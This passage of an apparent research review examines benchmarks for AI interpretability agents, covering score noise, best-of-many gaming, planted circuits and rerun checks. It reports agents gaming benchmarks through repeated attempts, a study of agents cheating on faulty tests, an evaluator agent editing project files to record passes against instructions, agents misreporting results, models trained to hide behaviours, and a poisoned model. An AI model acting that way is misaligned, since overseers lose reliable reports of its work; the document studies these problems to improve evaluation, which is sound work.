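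In an extreme case, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions of the same latent, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The detection score was 0.650 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the passages used for scoring.

Averaging over latents doesn't always remove the variation between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score for over 200 latents ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 across the five draws. If the random variation in each latent's score were independent, the average would typically vary by only about 0.02, so something in each draw must have affected many latents at once. The average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629.

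Detection is therefore the best of the four for comparing interpreters, provided they all describe the same latents and are tested on the same passages. Chanin reran SAEBench's description test on a fixed set of 1,000 latents and found a standard deviation of 0.002 in the average score, compared with 0.004 when each run sampled new latents. With the smaller deviation, a difference of about 0.008 between two interpreters would be reliable.

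Scores for single descriptions are much less reliable. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between latents. Across draws, van der Ben and colleagues measured it at 0.178 for detection on Pythia and 0.071 on Apertus. If one draw has reliability $R$, the average of $m$ draws has:

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}$$

Reaching the recommended minimum of 0.5 would take five draws on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. If an interpreter claims to have explained a particular latent, such as one for deception, its score would need at least that many draws to be meaningful.

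### The best of many attempts

An AI agent can also raise its score by trying many times. Once setup is complete, TPP takes about two minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, so an agent could test 50 variants in 100 minutes. Suppose all the variants are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$ and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best of $n$ is:

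$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma\, n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the density of a standard normal variable at $z$, and $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the probability that the other $n-1$ scores all fall below $z$. The expected best of 5 scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 50 about 2.25, and the best of 1,000 about 3.24. Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen attempts.

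The noise that Chanin measured on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents gives these results for 50 attempts:

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected best of 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 90% |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.141 | 50% |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 10% |
| Description scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.848 | 1% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.765 | 0.3% |

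An agent could report a 50% improvement on TPP at $N=50$ without improving anything. On sae-probes, the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents both score 0.763, so even a seemingly negligible gain of 0.002 would put one ahead of the other.

The 50% figure is rough because it rests on only five runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate, which would put the gain between 30% and about 145%. The same calculation gives gains of 15% to 41% on the other three SAEs in Chanin's noise measurements. If the agent tests every variant with the same seed, the variants share part of the noise, and that part doesn't affect which one scores highest.

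A significance threshold gives less protection against false positives after a search. For single runs of TPP at $N=50$, the smallest reliable difference is 0.083, well above the expected gain of 0.047. If the estimated standard deviation is right, one SAE beats an equally good baseline by at least 0.083 about 0.3% of the time, but the best of 50 does so about 6% of the time.

If the benchmark reruns the winner with new seeds, this advantage disappears and the winner's expected score returns to 0.094. The benchmark has to leave out the original run, because averaging it with four new ones would still give about 0.103, which is 10% higher. New evaluation seeds are enough for a claim about one particular SAE. If the agent claims to have found a better design, it also has to train that design again with new training seeds.

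If the agent has fitted the SAE to the benchmark's public concepts, testing on private concepts helps but new seeds don't. The agent can still search on the private data, though, if the test reports a score after every submission. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions to MIB's private multiple-choice test of 50 questions, each with a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the expected top score would be nearly 93%. Similar submissions tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual gain would be smaller.

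Limiting the number of submissions reduces this gain. With three submissions, the expected gain in the same example falls from about 13 points to 5. The limit has to cover all the agents working together, or 50 agents with one submission each could run the same search.

Instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 7% of agents cheated on programming tasks with a faulty test when working alone, compared with 33% in the first round when working in teams. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. A benchmark that promises to accept whatever scores highest could have a similar effect.

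## Benchmarks built for AI interpreters

SAEBench scores only the latent descriptions that its own pipeline generates, and MIB does not score written explanations, so in 2026 researchers built separate tests for AI systems that write their own explanations. The main difficulty is finding a standard to grade these explanations against. The tests below use published papers, circuits planted in advance, downstream scores, rerun code and the model's behaviour on edited prompts.

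### Matching the explanations in published papers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. Two of the circuits perform indirect object identification (IOI), one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The others handle greater-than comparisons, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. Each circuit has between 8 and 64 components.

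The agent received the list of components and 20 prompts. For each component, it could look at attention patterns, translate intermediate vectors into the tokens they make more likely, and replace the component's output with its value on another prompt. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It stopped after 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 graded the explanations by matching each one to a description in the original paper. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the description of the component's own group.

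This makes the grading a multiple-choice test. The greater-than circuit has only two groups, so random matching would be right about half the time. A vague explanation can also pass if it is slightly closer to the right description than to the others.

The agent's scores were fairly high, though it did not consistently match the experts. But a much simpler baseline did about as well. In it, Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and explained each component in one pass, with no follow-up. Either the agent learned little from its extra experiments, or the grading doesn't measure what it learned. Haklay and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because the agent did design sensible tests, such as checking whether a head that handles "gave a drink to" also works with other verbs. The grade depends only on the final answer, so the agent gets no credit for the tests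 themselves.

The expert answers can also be wrong, so an agent could lose marks for an accurate report. A paper on Pythia-160M described one head in the IOI circuit as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

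Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the IOI circuit before running any experiments, it listed the heads by number and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing them as well. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the memorisation. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude didn't recall the paper but guessed a similar algorithm.

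To find out how much the answers depended on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled copies of themselves:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy on IOI hardly changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell substantially, so memory alone can't account for the scores. The stable accuracy before the fall is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to one token and 0.02 to each of the others. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the right token typically shows 0.28 and a random wrong token 0.64. Claude could still have found the pattern by comparing prompts, if the right token keeps its role in the sentence while the wrong one changes, or it could have filled the gaps from memory.

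### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a second test that doesn't need expert answers. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged the weights that decide where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that decide what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two exchanges:

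$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token probabilities are the same before and after the exchange. The distances then give each head a silhouette score. If $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is:

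$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33, and a head that fits better in another group gets a negative score. These are the averages for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way:

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-pass baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
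| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups score well above random ones on every circuit, which is good evidence that the test measures something real. Across repeated runs, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to be closer to the published ones, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74 on four circuits. The correlation was only 0.03 on the Pythia-160M circuit, which contains the doubtful previous-token head, but one head out of 14 is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation.

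The test grades only the grouping, so an agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would get the same score. An agent that had memorised the published IOI groups would also match the experts' score of 0.21 without running any experiments. The distances can mislead too. Two heads with little effect on the output look interchangeable even if they do different things, while two heads in distant layers may do the same job but fail when exchanged because their inputs are encoded differently.

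### Circuits planted in advance

Memorisation is less of a problem when a benchmark uses obscure circuits whose function is known for certain. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduced such a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. It uses 84 small transformers from InterpBench, each trained to implement a known program. One computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so on the input "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in its first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results. Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two indirect object identification (IOI) models because agents might recall that circuit.

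The agent receives the circuit and five input-output examples. It has to give each of the 163 components one of five role tags (such as "indicator" for the MLP above), describe the component in words, and work out the overall task. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the descriptions against the known program, and the lower grade counts. On a sample of ten circuits, their grades agreed well with human grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for components and 0.80 for tasks.

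Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it with an intervention such as ablation. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. They ran it on four models:

| Model | Role tags | Descriptions | Overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
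| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role tags are easier to predict than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 0.44. The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

Testing hypotheses was harder than proposing them. On 17 components that people checked by hand, the three stronger models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker, with an average rating of 1.24. In one weak plan, the hypothesis was that a component collects information from earlier tokens, but the proposed experiment did not test whether it does.

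However, testing improves scores on the benchmark only slightly. When Khan and colleagues removed the whole testing stage, GPT-5.4's description score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 and Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE, but its role tags and descriptions were worse. It intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four cases it never loaded the model and inferred the task from the examples.

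Khan and colleagues rightly insist that an explanation needs a causal test even if it turns out to be correct. But their scoring doesn't require one, because a correct guess gets full marks. Withholding the five examples would at least force an agent to run the model.

Success on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the planted circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer when the component's output only correlated with it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but a drop this large suggests that naturally trained circuits contain sources of error that the planted ones lack.

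### Searching a dictionary for one concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can find a concept in an SAE. The agent gets a concept, such as the Portuguese language or clinical symptom reports, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It writes its own texts, sees which latents fire on them, and submits one latent. The 20 tasks cover layers 9 and 20.

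Good agents write texts designed to rule out a candidate latent. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent for cats, it found one that fired strongly on sentences about them. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and because the latent fired on those too, it concluded that the latent responds to the letters "cat". But the same model misread its own results in another case. When looking for a latent for Portuguese, it submitted one that had averaged higher on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81).

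The grade is the average of three scores, and two of them put the latent to work in the same way as the downstream tasks in earlier sections. The activation score measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as English texts about Portuguese:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

For the steering score, the benchmark steers the model with the latent while the model answers 20 ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer expresses the concept. The benchmark subtracts a control rating $C$ from the average rating $T$ and scales the difference to run from 0 to 100. $C$ is the average for the unmodified model or for a random direction of the same length, whichever is higher:

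$$\text{Steering} = 25\,\max(0,\ T - C)$$

The remaining score compares the submitted latent with a reference latent chosen by experts. If $r_f$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ are the average positions of the two latents when the whole dictionary is sorted by activation on texts about the concept, the score is:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Tan and colleagues tested ten models, each with three attempts per task. These are six of the results:

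| Submitted by | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents come close to the experts at separating texts but reach about half their steering score. This fits the results from AxBench and later work on choosing latents by their effect, where steering with a latent that detects a concept often failed to produce that concept. The gap is less surprising because the agents could not test steering before submitting.

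The overall gap of about 20 points exaggerates how much worse the agents' latents are. For Kimi K3, 43% of the gap comes from the rank score, on which the experts get 100 by definition. In one attempt at Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a latent that separated the texts perfectly, as the experts' latent did, and steered slightly better (88.8 compared with 85.0). Because its average position was 643, compared with 13 for the experts' latent, it got a rank score of 4 and an overall score of 64, while the experts got 95. Someone who wanted to detect Portuguese or make the model write it would have little reason to prefer the experts' latent.

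The experts also had an unfair advantage on the activation score, because Tan and colleagues had checked most of their latents on the texts that the benchmark uses for scoring, while the agents never saw these texts.

Finally, the steering score doesn't measure whether the answer is still usable. On the task about property listings, two latents submitted by agents had steering scores of 90 and 94, far above the experts' 39, but 33% and 53% of the steered answers were broken, for example by endless repetition. Tan and colleagues record this damage separately. Multiplying the two measures would keep an agent from gaining by damaging the answers. AxBench does this in effect by giving incoherent text a score of zero.

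### Rerunning the research

An agent that carries out a whole investigation produces code and data as well as a conclusion. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent to check all three. It runs on Claude Code and uses yes-or-no checklists to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and gives the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new models or data.

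They tried it in February 2026 on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known work and ten open-ended, and people wrote the other ten. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed a coherence check.

Someone who read only an agent's report would miss some failures. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. Another wrote that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis about IOI, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. This looks like the memorisation problem again, with the agent repeating the published conclusion despite its own evidence against it.

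Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51. The comparison favours MechEvalAgent somewhat, because each project had one human reviewer but three automated runs, and a check counted as failed if it failed in any of the three runs. Many of the disagreements also concerned repetitive code, which doesn't make a result false. Still, the experts, who were three of the paper's authors, gave MechEvalAgent's assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5, so they seem to have accepted most of the extra problems as real.

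The full system, which ran the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed on about 45% on average. Random guessing on these yes-or-no checks would give 50%.

In early runs, the evaluator itself sometimes edited a project's source files so that it could record a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter file permissions and version control. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker behind MechEvalAgent acknowledged that the field doesn't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators.

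### Whether interpretability tools help an agent

The tests so far assume that an agent with interpretability tools will understand a model better than one without. Adam Karvonen, who led the SAEBench paper, tested this assumption with colleagues at Anthropic in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether such tools help an agent predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt.

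They first collected odd behaviours from real conversations. In one, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a function called randomNum(max, min), and the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When an investigating agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Each such experiment becomes a yes-or-no question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if by at most 15. Questions where the answer is no are hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigating agent had selected as worth trying.

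Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools. An SAE tool listed the 15 most active latents at chosen tokens, with their descriptions. Another tool described an activation in free text, and the third answered questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings overnight.

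The tools' output influenced the predictor's answers but misled it about as often as it helped, probably because the output almost never connected cause and effect. For the misnamed function, an SAE might show latents for parameter names and numerical ranges, which are already obvious from the conversation. The free-text tool's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

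Similar tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, provides 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and measures which tools help an agent find it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this kind of training leaves easily noticed traces, such as an active concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. A natural error has no such trace, because its cause is something ordinary in the prompt. If they are right, success with planted behaviours is weak evidence that a tool will work on natural ones.

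The agent can also be at fault. *AuditBench* found that agents don't always use a tool well, even when it suggests correct hypotheses. The night of optimisation makes this explanation less likely for Karvonen and colleagues' result but doesn't rule it out.

This is strong evidence against three tools on one kind of question, but much weaker evidence against interpretability in general. All three tools only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions, such as the swaps in MIB, because an agent could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a score is possible without intervening. In practice, nobody would need to predict these outcomes, since running the edited prompt is easy. The harder cases are those where no edit can answer the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

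### What each source of truth can detect

| Source of truth | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert papers | Explanations that conflict with a careful human study | Mistakes in the study, memorised answers and new discoveries |
| Interchangeable components | Heads grouped with others that behave differently | Wrong descriptions of a correct group |
| Planted circuits | Plausible but false accounts of a component | Lucky guesses, and errors that arise only in natural models |
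| Downstream scores | Latents that don't work when used | Damage that the score leaves out |
| Rerun code | Unreported shortcuts and conclusions that the results contradict | Careful experiments that answer the wrong question |
| Edited prompts | Explanations that predict the wrong behaviour | False claims about the internal mechanism |

Checking explanations against a planted circuit catches false ones even when the agent's code is well written, but it misses correct guesses that no experiment supports. Rerunning the agent's code catches those. A benchmark that planted the circuit and also required the agent to submit working code for its causal tests would have caught Claude Code's four guesses.

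Detecting memorised answers requires a different method. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves that no score computed from a single run on the original evidence can show whether an answer depends on that evidence, because for any such run one can construct a second agent that behaves identically but would have given the same answer on different data. The paper therefore reruns each agent with the data removed, replaced by data with no effect in it, or altered to support another answer.

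For circuits, a simple version would be to renumber the attention heads within each layer. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so their order doesn't affect what the model computes. If the published "name mover" head 9.9 became head 9.2, an agent relying on memory would describe the wrong head, while one relying on experiments would be unaffected. An agent could still guess the general algorithm, as Claude did for objects in boxes.

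### Results from newer models

None of these benchmarks has scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. The closest evidence comes from a study of much smaller networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) gave both models only a network's weights and asked which game the network plays. Both were right 12 times out of 12, and their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Haklay and colleagues' agent used a still older model, so its scores are probably a poor guide to current agents.

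Goworek and colleagues also graded explanations without a judge. They asked models to write a Python program equivalent to a network that plays the game Breakout, and let them analyse the network's weights but not run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is a much stricter test than matching a description. But Astra had written that network itself, by choosing 815 weights and leaving the other 19,671 at zero, so the network was far tidier than a trained one.

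On three new games with normally trained networks, Astra worked out where objects appear on the board but mostly missed how the games work, such as what each action does. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra also picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

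*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude. Claude used only the weights to find the head that copies earlier text in every small character-level language model it analysed, and its ranking of the heads matched their measured copying scores perfectly. When asked what data a network had been trained on, Claude guessed from general knowledge, though it sometimes gave these guesses a suitably low confidence of 0.3 to 0.4.
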